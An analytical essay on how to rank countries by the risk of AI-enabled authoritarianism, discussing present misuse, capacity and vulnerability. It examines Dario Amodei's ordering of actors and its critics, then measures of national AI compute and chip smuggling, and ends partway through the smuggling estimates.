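# Ranking Countries by the Risk of AI-Enabled Authoritarianism

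## What is being ranked when countries are compared for AI-enabled authoritarian risk?

AI-enabled authoritarianism is the use of artificial intelligence to concentrate power, suppress dissent or escape accountability. Governments can do this whether they are formally democracies or autocracies. Researchers have compared countries by how far the practice has gone or could go, and some have ranked them. These comparisons matter in practice because a government deciding which countries may buy advanced AI chips has to make some judgement of this kind.

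Systematic comparison began in 2019 with the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, a count of AI surveillance by country. It covers 176 countries and does not separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. In 2025 and 2026 interest widened to general-purpose AI, which can write, program, analyse and plan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops such AI, ranked the actors whose use of it he feared most. Two such lists can disagree about a country even when they agree on the facts, because they are meant to measure different things.

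### Regimes and practices

Political scientists usually treat authoritarianism as a type of regime. A common classification, from the V-Dem Institute at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, has four types. A closed autocracy does not let voters choose the ruler in a multiparty election. An electoral autocracy holds such elections but rigs or restricts them. An electoral democracy holds fair ones, and a liberal democracy also has courts, a legislature and rights strong enough to constrain the executive. At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, according to the V-Dem summary in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*.

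Other scholars start from conduct rather than regime type. Glasius (2018), in *What authoritarianism is … and is not*, objected that regime classes make authoritarianism a leftover category, lean too heavily on elections and assume that only whole states can be authoritarian. Her alternative, set out in Democratic Audit's *Taking off the blinkers* (2018), puts "the sabotage of accountability" at the core. She defines an authoritarian practice as an organised pattern of action that stops people from holding those with power over them to account. She also warned against stretching the term to cover every harm, such as discrimination, corruption or inequality. By that standard, a welfare algorithm that wrongly flags immigrants is harmful, but it counts as an authoritarian practice only if someone is also using it to evade scrutiny or to shut people out of political life.

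Work on AI has mostly followed the practice approach. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) decline to label any regime authoritarian. They use "AI-enabled authoritarianism" to mean machine learning that strengthens executives and erodes basic rights, and stress that this happens in countries most people call liberal democracies.

The best evidence for looking at practices comes from Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, who traced six AI systems through ten stages, from the first idea to the present state. The six were:

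- licence-plate cameras in the United States
- police face-recognition vans in Britain
- a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam
- Lavender, with which the Israeli military identified targets in Gaza
- a policing platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live
- Sfera, the face-payment system of the Moscow metro

They expected the dangerous features to differ by regime, but found no clear division. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 the authorities had reportedly used it to identify and detain 141 residents over protests. American police must log a reason for each search of the licence-plate database, but they often enter reasons too vague for a useful audit.

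Sania and colleagues chose publicly documented systems and searched them for features that enable abuse, leaving the features that restrain it for later work. Their study can therefore support the claim that similar tools and habits appear under very different governments, but not the claim that the danger is equal. Amsterdam's system was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled, after a series of bias audits. This is only one case, but it fits the older view that the type of regime affects what happens once someone finds a fault.

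### The technology and its feared uses

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in datacenters, that developers use to train and run AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts the software and buildings around the chips as compute. A government would need a great deal of compute to analyse a whole population's messages with an AI model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

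Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private, but developers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. The best open-weight models trail the best released closed models by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates compare released models, and companies may have had stronger ones in private. Even so, a country with no AI industry can get a model only a few months behind the best released ones for free, so the chips to run it at scale are harder to get than the model.

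Amodei describes the four uses of AI that analysts particularly fear. In AI surveillance, a government uses models to search intercepted messages and recorded conversations for disloyal people, including those who have never openly criticised it. In AI propaganda, a system collects information about a person over months or years and gradually shapes their beliefs. Fully autonomous weapons, especially swarms of armed drones, could defeat an army or follow citizens without soldiers to operate them. A government could also use AI for strategic advice on diplomacy, war and economic policy, which would help it make better use of its other resources. Amodei accepts that democracies have legitimate defensive reasons to want autonomous weapons and strategic advice, but he regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate for any government.

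### Present misuse, capacity and vulnerability

A ranking of countries by AI-enabled authoritarian risk may measure any of three things. Present misuse is what a state already does with AI against people's rights. Capacity for misuse is what it could do with the chips, models, cameras and databases it can access, if it chose to. Vulnerability is how easily the state could become more authoritarian. Three hypothetical countries illustrate how much rankings based on these measures can differ.

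Tarsk is a poor dictatorship. Its police bought face-recognition software abroad, used it to match protest footage to identity-card photographs, and jailed 300 people. The country has few chips and no AI developer, and its courts lost their independence decades ago.

Meridon is a rich one-party state whose companies train AI models close to the frontier. Its government owns large datacenters and runs a database that links tax, travel and medical records to street cameras. Observers recorded a few dozen political arrests there last year, and judges still sometimes rule against a ministry.

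Halvia is a democracy with a lively press and no known case of AI being used against critics. It rents most of its computing from foreign cloud companies. Its prime minister has just packed the constitutional court, moved the data-protection regulator into the interior ministry and proposed to merge the police and welfare databases.

Tarsk comes first on present misuse, Meridon on capacity and Halvia on vulnerability. None of these orderings is wrong. Averaging each country's three places to make a single list would put Meridon at the top and Tarsk at the bottom. Tarsk would come last even though it has 300 protesters in prison, because it has little technology and few freedoms left to lose.

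The three measures also draw on different kinds of evidence. Assessments of present misuse rely on what observers have recorded, so they lag behind events and miss what governments hide. Capacity can partly be measured by counting the equipment a state owns, although that equipment may work badly. Vulnerability is a forecast, and the conditions behind it can change quickly. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*, which presents V-Dem's 2026 findings, reports that the US score for liberal democracy fell by 24 percent within one year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. Sania and colleagues had listed it as one, using material gathered mostly in July and August 2025.

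A fall of 31 places needs careful interpretation because a change in rank depends on how many other countries have similar scores, as well as on the country itself. V-Dem also scores elections only in national election years, so the American fall in 2025 reflects no new assessment of elections. Even so, a country's standing can change a good deal between editions of an index, which is a problem for anyone ranking vulnerability.

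People who build an index must also decide how to score countries that are already autocracies. If vulnerability means only the loss of democracy, these countries score low because they have none to lose. But V-Dem's researchers report autocracy deepening in states that were already autocratic, and an index could reasonably count that too. Tarsk would then rank higher, depending on how much harsher its rulers could still become.

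### Danger at home and danger abroad

A state can use AI against its own population or against other states, and a country may pose much more of one danger than the other. Barez and colleagues survey only what governments do to their own citizens. They exclude foreign targets and the power of private companies, but say they do not consider these less important. Amodei worries about both repression and conquest, and most of all about a global dictatorship that combines them.

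To threaten another country, a government needs an advantage over that country's army, cyber defences and AI. It can repress its own people with an advantage only over them, and they have no datacenters or drones. Amodei concludes that several powers might hold one another in check while each went on repressing its own population. A ranking made for defence planners will tend to favour the large AI powers and may place a small, brutal state very low, so it would be a mistake for a human rights organisation to use it to decide where to send staff.

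Some cases fall between the two. Sania and colleagues say Lavender belongs in a study of authoritarian practices, but the people in Gaza it marked as targets were not citizens of the state that ran it. Anyone compiling a ranking has to decide whether to count people under a state's military power as part of its population.

### Capability, willingness and constraint

Three factors help to sort the evidence. Capability is what a government has the technical means to do. Willingness is how inclined it is to use those means against people's rights. Constraint is whatever could stop it, such as courts, elections, journalists or officials who refuse an order. Capacity for misuse, as defined above, depends almost entirely on capability. Present misuse occurs where a government has both capability and willingness and nothing has stopped it. Vulnerability depends on how quickly willingness could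 rise or constraint could fail.

Rankings draw on four types of indicators, some of which fit AI-enabled authoritarian risk better than others. State legitimacy, the least familiar of the four, is a government's accepted right to rule, either in principle or as the governed believe it to be.

| Indicator family | Typical evidence | Place in the frame | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Chips, datacenters, leading models | Capability | Countries can rent chips and download models that they did not build |
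| Surveillance infrastructure | Cameras, interception systems, linked databases | Capability, and some sign of willingness | Owning a system does not prove that it works or that its use is unlawful |
| Documented repression | Political arrests, censorship, attacks on critics | Willingness | Frightened people protest less, and closed states admit fewer observers |
| State legitimacy | Fair elections, protected rights, public trust | Constraint, and some bearing on willingness | A popular government may still answer to nobody |

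Writers disagree about how much weight AI capability deserves. Sania and colleagues hold that the harm does not depend on highly capable models. They cite investigations which reported that advanced cameras in Xinjiang fed a platform that used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Amodei's worst cases require AI far stronger than anything in that system. Someone ranking present misuse can follow Sania and colleagues and give frontier models little weight, but that would be hard to defend in a ranking of what states could do in several years.

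A government can also have the equipment and still lack control. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that judges 99 percent of people correctly in a city of a million, where one citizen in ten thousand is a threat to the regime. The system catches 99 of the 100 threats but wrongly flags about 10,000 other people, so only about one alert in a hundred is correct. The police can either ignore most of the alerts, which wastes the system, or act on them and turn thousands of harmless people against the government.

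Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they add that no amount of processing power can change this. If better models raised the accuracy to 99.99 percent, half of the alerts would be correct. Their argument also requires the targets to be rare, which is true of active organisers but may not be true of people who dislike their government. If a fifth of the same city were disaffected, a system with 99 percent accuracy would produce the kind of list Amodei fears, with about 96 percent of the names correct. These accuracy figures are all assumptions, and political loyalty is surely harder to read than a face. Two of their other objections are stronger: citizens change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and local officials doctor the data to please their superiors. They also describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they believe the state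 sees more than it does. A count of cameras may therefore overstate how much a government knows while understating how much people fear it.

Constraint is the hardest part of the frame to measure, and AI may alter it directly. Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and many of those people will only go so far. He sees a similar risk in democracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on the public. If he is right, capability and constraint are not independent, and a country could lose a check on power without any change to its laws or courts. None of the four indicator families measures how many officials, soldiers and engineers would have to cooperate for an unlawful order to take effect.

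## Which actors does Dario Amodei's ranking put first, and why?

Amodei's ranking appears in the part of *The Adolescence of Technology* about the use of AI to seize power. He gives three grounds for worrying about an actor: it has a great deal of access to AI, it already holds great political power, or it has a history of repression. He then lists four actors "in order of severity":

1. the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China
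2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. non-democratic countries with large datacenters
4. AI companies

Amodei's ranking is about a future technology he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. In January 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He ordered the actors by how much harm he thought each could do with such a system, and gave no scores.

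Amodei's ranking omits terrorists and other small actors. He explains in a footnote that an actor must overcome everyone else to seize power, so the danger lies with the strongest actors and those closest to AI. Destruction takes much less power if the weapon is hard to defend against, as with an engineered virus, and he covers that risk in a separate chapter. His reasoning works for conquest but less well for repression, because a provincial police chief could use AI to silence local critics without being able to overcome anyone else.

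### The reasons for each place

Amodei ranks the CCP first because China combines AI strength, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state more than any other country. He considers China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake the United States. He points to the party's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, its suspected use of TikTok's algorithm for propaganda, and its sale of surveillance technology to other autocracies. He writes that he feels no animus towards China and that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer.

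Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second, even though he wants to arm them with it. He fears that AI would let their governments bypass the safeguards that protect the population, and he says some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

Most countries in the third group have no company that trains frontier models. They could run models trained elsewhere at scale, perhaps after seizing a foreign company's datacenter, but could not advance the frontier. Amodei qualifies this entry more than the others. In a footnote, he says that such datacenters pose little risk unless they are very large, and that some could help democracies compete with China. He still advises caution about very large ones where the rule of law is weak.

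Amodei mentions North Korea only in a parenthesis in this third entry. He accepts that it is more repressive than China but sets it aside because it has no significant AI industry. The same reasoning would exclude Tarsk, the poor dictatorship in the earlier example.

Amodei ranks AI companies last, below the states, mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But they train the frontier models, know the most about using them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people a day. Amodei says they could use their products to brainwash those users.

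### The rule behind the order

The three criteria are joined by "or", so meeting any one of them is enough to qualify, but this doesn't explain the order of the list. It doesn't fully explain who is on the list either, since North Korea plainly has a history of repression and is left out. Amodei must be using some other rule, and a rough experiment helps to find it. The scores below, from 0 to 3, are invented to match his descriptions.

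| Actor | Access to AI | Political power | History of repression | Sum | Access × (power + repression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Competitive democracies | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Non-democracies with large datacenters | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| AI companies | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| North Korea | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Adding the scores puts North Korea above AI companies, which contradicts the essay. Multiplying by the access score comes closer to the essay's ranking, because an actor without AI then scores zero, however brutal it is. The only remaining difference is a tie for first place. Raising China's access score to 3, to reflect the chance that it overtakes the United States, brings its total to 18 and puts it clearly first. So China's first place depends partly on a forecast, unless repression is given more weight than it has here.

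Including the history of repression brings China level with the democracies and moves the datacenter states above the companies. Without it, multiplying access by power gives the democracies a score of 9, China 6, the companies 3 and the datacenter states 2.

Democracies rank second because they have both frontier AI and the machinery of a state. Frontier AI alone would not be enough, since AI companies also have it and rank lower. A history of repression does not explain the ranking, because democracies would score 9 without one, still well above the datacenter states. Amodei's reasons for worrying about democracies do not explain it either, because weak safeguards are a greater problem in countries that never had strong ones.

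Amodei ranks actors mainly by their capacity for misuse. Present misuse helps him distinguish between actors that already have AI, and he considers vulnerability only in his remark about eroding safeguards. A democracy like Halvia, which rents its computing and is dismantling its courts, would not appear in the ranking.

The categories also overlap. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, describes Chinese AI laboratories as under the Chinese Communist Party's jurisdiction and control. If so, they belong to both the first and fourth entries, and the separate worry about companies mostly concerns American ones.

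### The danger to China's people and the danger to other countries

Amodei claims that the CCP could use AI to repress China's population more completely than any government has before, and that a Chinese lead in AI could let the party dominate other countries. Existing surveillance in Xinjiang is good evidence for the first claim but does not establish the second.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei in the American magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not show that the country threatens anyone else. It proposes judging that threat by whether a state is aggressive, and by this test it considers the United States much more dangerous than China. Its examples include the seizure of Venezuela's president, attempts to change the governments of Iran and Cuba, and threats to take Greenland. It adds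 that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which weapons that one state builds for defence look to its rivals like preparations for attack, so they arm themselves too.

The magazine is right that repression at home is not evidence of plans for conquest. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight one another, but that does not show how a democracy will treat an autocracy. However, the magazine's own test, past aggression, only shows what a state did under the balance of power at the time. A state that stronger rivals deterred may behave differently once it is ahead. The article also leaves out Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force.

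Amodei's essay contains two arguments that bear on the objection. The first is that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead until nobody can catch up. He wants to make sure that no authoritarian country reaches that position first. This explains how a lead might turn into domination, but it applies to any leader. To prefer an American lead, one also has to believe that a democracy would use overwhelming power over other countries with more restraint.

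The safeguards Amodei cites do little to support that belief. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the army for policing. Both protect people inside the United States but offer little protection to foreigners abroad. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons in *Policy on the AI Exponential* but defended their use against foreign adversaries. Yao Xu and Guo Borui reply in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, that a framework truly meant to keep humanity safe would apply the limit everywhere.

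He also argues that even under a balance of power, autocracies could still repress people within their separate spheres. If he is right, there is reason to oppose AI-enabled autocracy even where it threatens nobody abroad. But in arguing this he concedes the magazine's point, since the argument makes the Chinese population the main victim and does not depend on Chinese aggression.

### From a lead in AI to domination

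In his June essay, Amodei compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and hoped that policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is still shorter than the lead in the comparison. A Chinese lead much shorter than three years would have to grow a great deal before it produced that kind of superiority, so the claim about domination depends heavily on the runaway advantage.

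Anthropic maintains that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", but Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that new models change the balance of power so quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also reports that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, which makes it doubtful that China would use AI better than the United States if their models were equal.

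Which view is right probably depends on how the AI is used. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so a lead of months could matter in cyber operations. Drone swarms, though, also need factories, supply lines and trained units. The history Ding cites is a weaker guide if AI greatly speeds up its own development. He considers this possibility, but his evidence is that a small OpenAI team for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and better models could make that cleanup unnecessary.

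In September 2026, Amodei returned to the subject in an essay saying that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances count for so little. A ranking of threats to other countries would need answers to these questions, though most of them would be unnecessary if it covered only repression at home.

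### How other readers would order the actors

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States. He supports keeping advanced chips from China but considers Amodei's adversarial framing unhelpful. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, behind the smaller autocracies, and Mowshowitz's only comment on that placement is "Curious." He thinks the advantage would go to whoever has the most capital and the most AI willing to cooperate, which would move companies up the ranking. He also expects AI to undermine democracy, because governments would no longer depend on large numbers of people for their economies and armies.

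Many readers in China saw versions of Amodei's essay that did not name the CCP, which his ranking puts first. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers 61 mainland sources on four Western essays, and 85 percent of those sources took no position. Only 18 percent of the sources on Amodei's essay mentioned competition between the United States and China. The financial news provider Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation that omitted the paragraph on the CCP, and a recruitment firm's version replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The study attributes such changes mostly to choices by individual contributors or editors. The essay's friendly reception in China therefore cannot be taken as agreement with the order of his ranking.

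The September essay drew criticism from Chinese state media. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), taken from the Global Times, quotes an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". According to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, a director at a Shenzhen AI institute, suggested that competition from Chinese open-source models may explain Amodei's position. About two weeks before the essay appeared, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) had already directed the charge of surveillance at Anthropic, citing a Chinese ministry's accusation that the company's programming tool could send users' location and identity data abroad without consent.

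These replies dispute Amodei's motives more than they offer another ranking. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, came closer to offering one in a blog post that spread widely in September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and the best AI. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. He considers AI companies the greatest danger, while Amodei ranks them last. Liu works for a competitor of both companies. He also broke off a passage about communism because he feared the censors, so his post cannot show how he would rank his own government if he could speak freely.

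### Amodei's stake in the order

Amodei runs an American AI company that would benefit from limits on its Chinese competitors' access to chips. The US government is also one of its customers. *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us*, an Australian reply in Pearls and Irritations, cites a $200 million Pentagon agreement from 2025 and his earlier job at the Chinese company Baidu. Yao and Guo add that his proposals may reassure investors before a possible stock listing, burden smaller competitors with testing costs, and repair relations with the Trump administration.

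The order suits Amodei's position at Anthropic. A competitor's government comes first, the government that buys from Anthropic appears only within a broad class of democracies, and companies like his own come last.

Some of Anthropic's conduct has been costly, however. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, said that it had refused to supply its models to businesses anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted regions. Anthropic also resisted the Pentagon's demand to allow "all lawful use" of its products. Platformer points out that almost no federal laws cover military AI, so that phrase would permit nearly anything. Fudan University's authors acknowledge that closeness to Washington did not protect Anthropic in June, when a US order restricting foreign access led it to switch off two models worldwide. These costs make it harder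 to argue that profit explains everything Amodei says, although a company can also accept losses for the sake of its reputation.

Amodei's financial interest does not make his ranking false. Others can check that China is a leading AI power and that it uses AI surveillance in Xinjiang. His interest matters more where the order depends on his own judgement, as with the speed of a runaway advantage or his low ranking of AI companies. He has expert knowledge of both but also a reason to prefer some answers, so independent evidence is especially valuable there.

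Amodei's emphasis on companies has changed since January. In June he compared the risk to the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state, and wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely be given full control of AI. In November he said that AI must be subject to legitimate democratic processes. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, an attempt Anthropic is part of.

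## How is a country's AI capability measured, and how much does compute reveal?

Amodei's ranking depends mainly on each actor's access to AI, but he gives no figures for that access. Analysts who have quantified national AI capability usually count leading models, skilled people or chips.

Models are the easiest part of a country's AI capability to count. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, counts 104 notable new language models from the United States, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, two from Britain and six from the rest of Europe. These counts are a fair sign of which countries have a strong AI industry, but a poor sign of what a government can do with AI, because any police force can download an open-weight model. The distribution is more lopsided when each model is weighted by the compute used to train it, with the United States and China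 accounting for nearly all of the total, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

Talent is harder to count, because engineers move between countries and there is no agreed definition of who qualifies. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists the share of employment with some "AI-related engagement" as 50 percent for South Korea, 16 percent for Finland and 0.14 percent for China. Finland's share is more than a hundred times China's, which is implausible under any single definition.

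Chips are a useful measure of a country's AI capability, partly because they can be tracked. They are expensive physical objects that few companies can make, so they leave traces in sales figures and customs records, and nobody can copy them the way they could copy a model. Compute also affects how good AI systems are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and calls this growth a major driver of better AI.

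### Converting chips into one unit

Analysts count different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s.

Peak speed is a better measure of capacity for training a model than for inference, or running the finished model. During training, chips process large batches of data and stay busy. When a model writes text, they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so memory and the links between chips matter more. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference in November 2026. Its *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A government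 that wants to use AI to read its citizens' messages needs capacity for inference, but it can use a model that someone else trained.

In 2024, Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the chips that public cloud companies had installed there. Countries with chips advanced enough to train powerful models formed a "Compute North". Those with only older chips, better suited to running models than training them, formed a "Compute South", and many countries had neither kind. This division helps show who could develop a frontier model, but it is less useful for assessing surveillance, because the older chips may be good enough for that and their location does not show who is using them.

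### Hosted, owned and accessible compute

A country has some chips on its territory, its companies and government own some at home or abroad, and its users can reach others over the internet. The numbers of chips hosted, owned and reachable can differ widely, as they do in Malaysia.

Malaysia has become a large host of Nvidia chips, but its government could hardly use them without knowing who has them. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials lacked proper records of the customers, and that he asked Washington for the importers' names. Chinese engineers may have used some of the chips. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models there and take them home. Most users would not need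 to travel, because "you can dial in remotely", as the compute researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

Ownership is far more concentrated than hosting. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But owners often rent out their chips. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), so a ranking by ownership can miss the companies that build the strongest models.

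Governments can also have authority over datacenters abroad that their countries' companies own or operate. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 existing and planned datacenter projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of the projects by investment value, while companies from the host country operated only 11 percent. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 percent. The US government can give legal orders to American firms wherever they work. Including datacenters on American soil, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim some authority over about 76 percent of the world's compute.

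That estimate uses investment as a stand-in for chips, and it concerns legal claims. The host country also has legal claims, and it controls the police. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to only one, while they link Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. They rightly caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government is in control.

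The origin of the chips reveals even less about a country's AI capability. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the cloud infrastructure behind America's lead also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

### China's share

Estimates of China's share of world compute vary from about 5 to 15 percent, mostly because they count different things. Pilz and colleagues searched public sources for AI supercomputers and found that, as of March 2025, China had 15 percent of their total performance and the United States had 75 percent. They think they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity but believe the split between countries is broadly right.

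Epoch AI has since worked from chip sales, which also cover unannounced machines. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That count excluded smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data in April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The median estimate in its *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. Those two fractions imply that China's share of the world's AI compute is about 9 percent when smuggled chips are included.

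Epoch AI's newest dataset on AI compute by country, last updated on 12 November 2026, combines customs records with domestic production figures. According to Epoch's 27 October summary, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers in China, March 2025 | 15% |
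| Epoch AI, owners | Chips of Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | China's compute with smuggled chips, end of 2025 | About 9% (implied) |
| Epoch AI, imports | Chips that ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |

The imports figure is the best of these for hosted compute, since it does not depend on companies announcing their datacenters. The dates of the figures also matter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a country's share from early 2025 is a share of a much smaller global total.

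China's accessible compute is much more uncertain. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria added up legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and probable use of Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague started from the work that Chinese AI companies need to do and got about 2.8 million, but admitted that much of this was guesswork. The cloud component could be far larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents for rented compute alone, out of some 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. The top of that range would put China ahead of the United States in accessible compute. It is surely too high, because the cloud companies have many other customers, but no public record rules it out.

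A count of the compute hosted in a country can include chips that are not in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The chips belong in China's total if it is meant to measure the compute China could soon use rather than the compute it is using now.

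### The TRG Datacenters list

China is second in every row of the table above but seventh in TRG's ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India.

| Country | H100-equivalents according to TRG Datacenters |
|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million |
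| China | 400,000 |
| United Kingdom | 120,000 |
| Finland | 72,000 |
| Germany | 51,000 |

TRG's figures cannot describe working machines, although TRG presents them as the distribution of AI power in 2025. The ten countries add up to about 79 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's records imply a world total of around 20 million in the spring of 2026. That total is inferred from a correction in April, when Epoch AI removed an error of about 1 million and described it as around 5 percent of the total.

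TRG's figures for the Emirates are also inconsistent with each other. It credits the country with 188,000 chips, each of which would need the computing power of 123 H100s to reach the listed total. In the largest smuggling case Epoch AI studied, the average chip was equivalent to less than two H100s, even though half were Nvidia's much newer B200s. TRG also lists 6.4 gigawatts of power for the Emirates, or about 280 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas Colossus, the xAI supercomputer that led the world in March 2025, needed about 1,500 watts per chip. Only chips far more energy-efficient than those in Colossus could account for the difference.

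The likely explanation is that TRG counted planned datacenters as if they already existed. It took its data from Epoch AI's list of AI clusters, which includes future sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same source to chart planned expansion up to 2030, but left out China because so little information exists about Chinese plans. A ranking that includes plans will therefore favor countries that announce large projects over those that don't disclose theirs.

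TRG's figure of 400,000 for China is too low even for existing chips, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is 660,000 H100-equivalents. If each of the Emirates' 188,000 chips counted as two H100s, the Emirates would have 376,000 and rank below China on TRG's own list. A reader worried about AI in the hands of autocracies would draw quite different conclusions from that ranking than from the published one.

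### How analysts estimate smuggling

Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute, so the quality of smuggling estimates matters to any ranking. Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways.

The first side is diversion, the point at which chips leave legal supply chains. The cases Epoch AI collected from indictments and investigative journalism total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors may have reached China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

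Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of what happened, but treats anything from a tenth to four-fifths as plausible. The resulting median estimate is 530,000.

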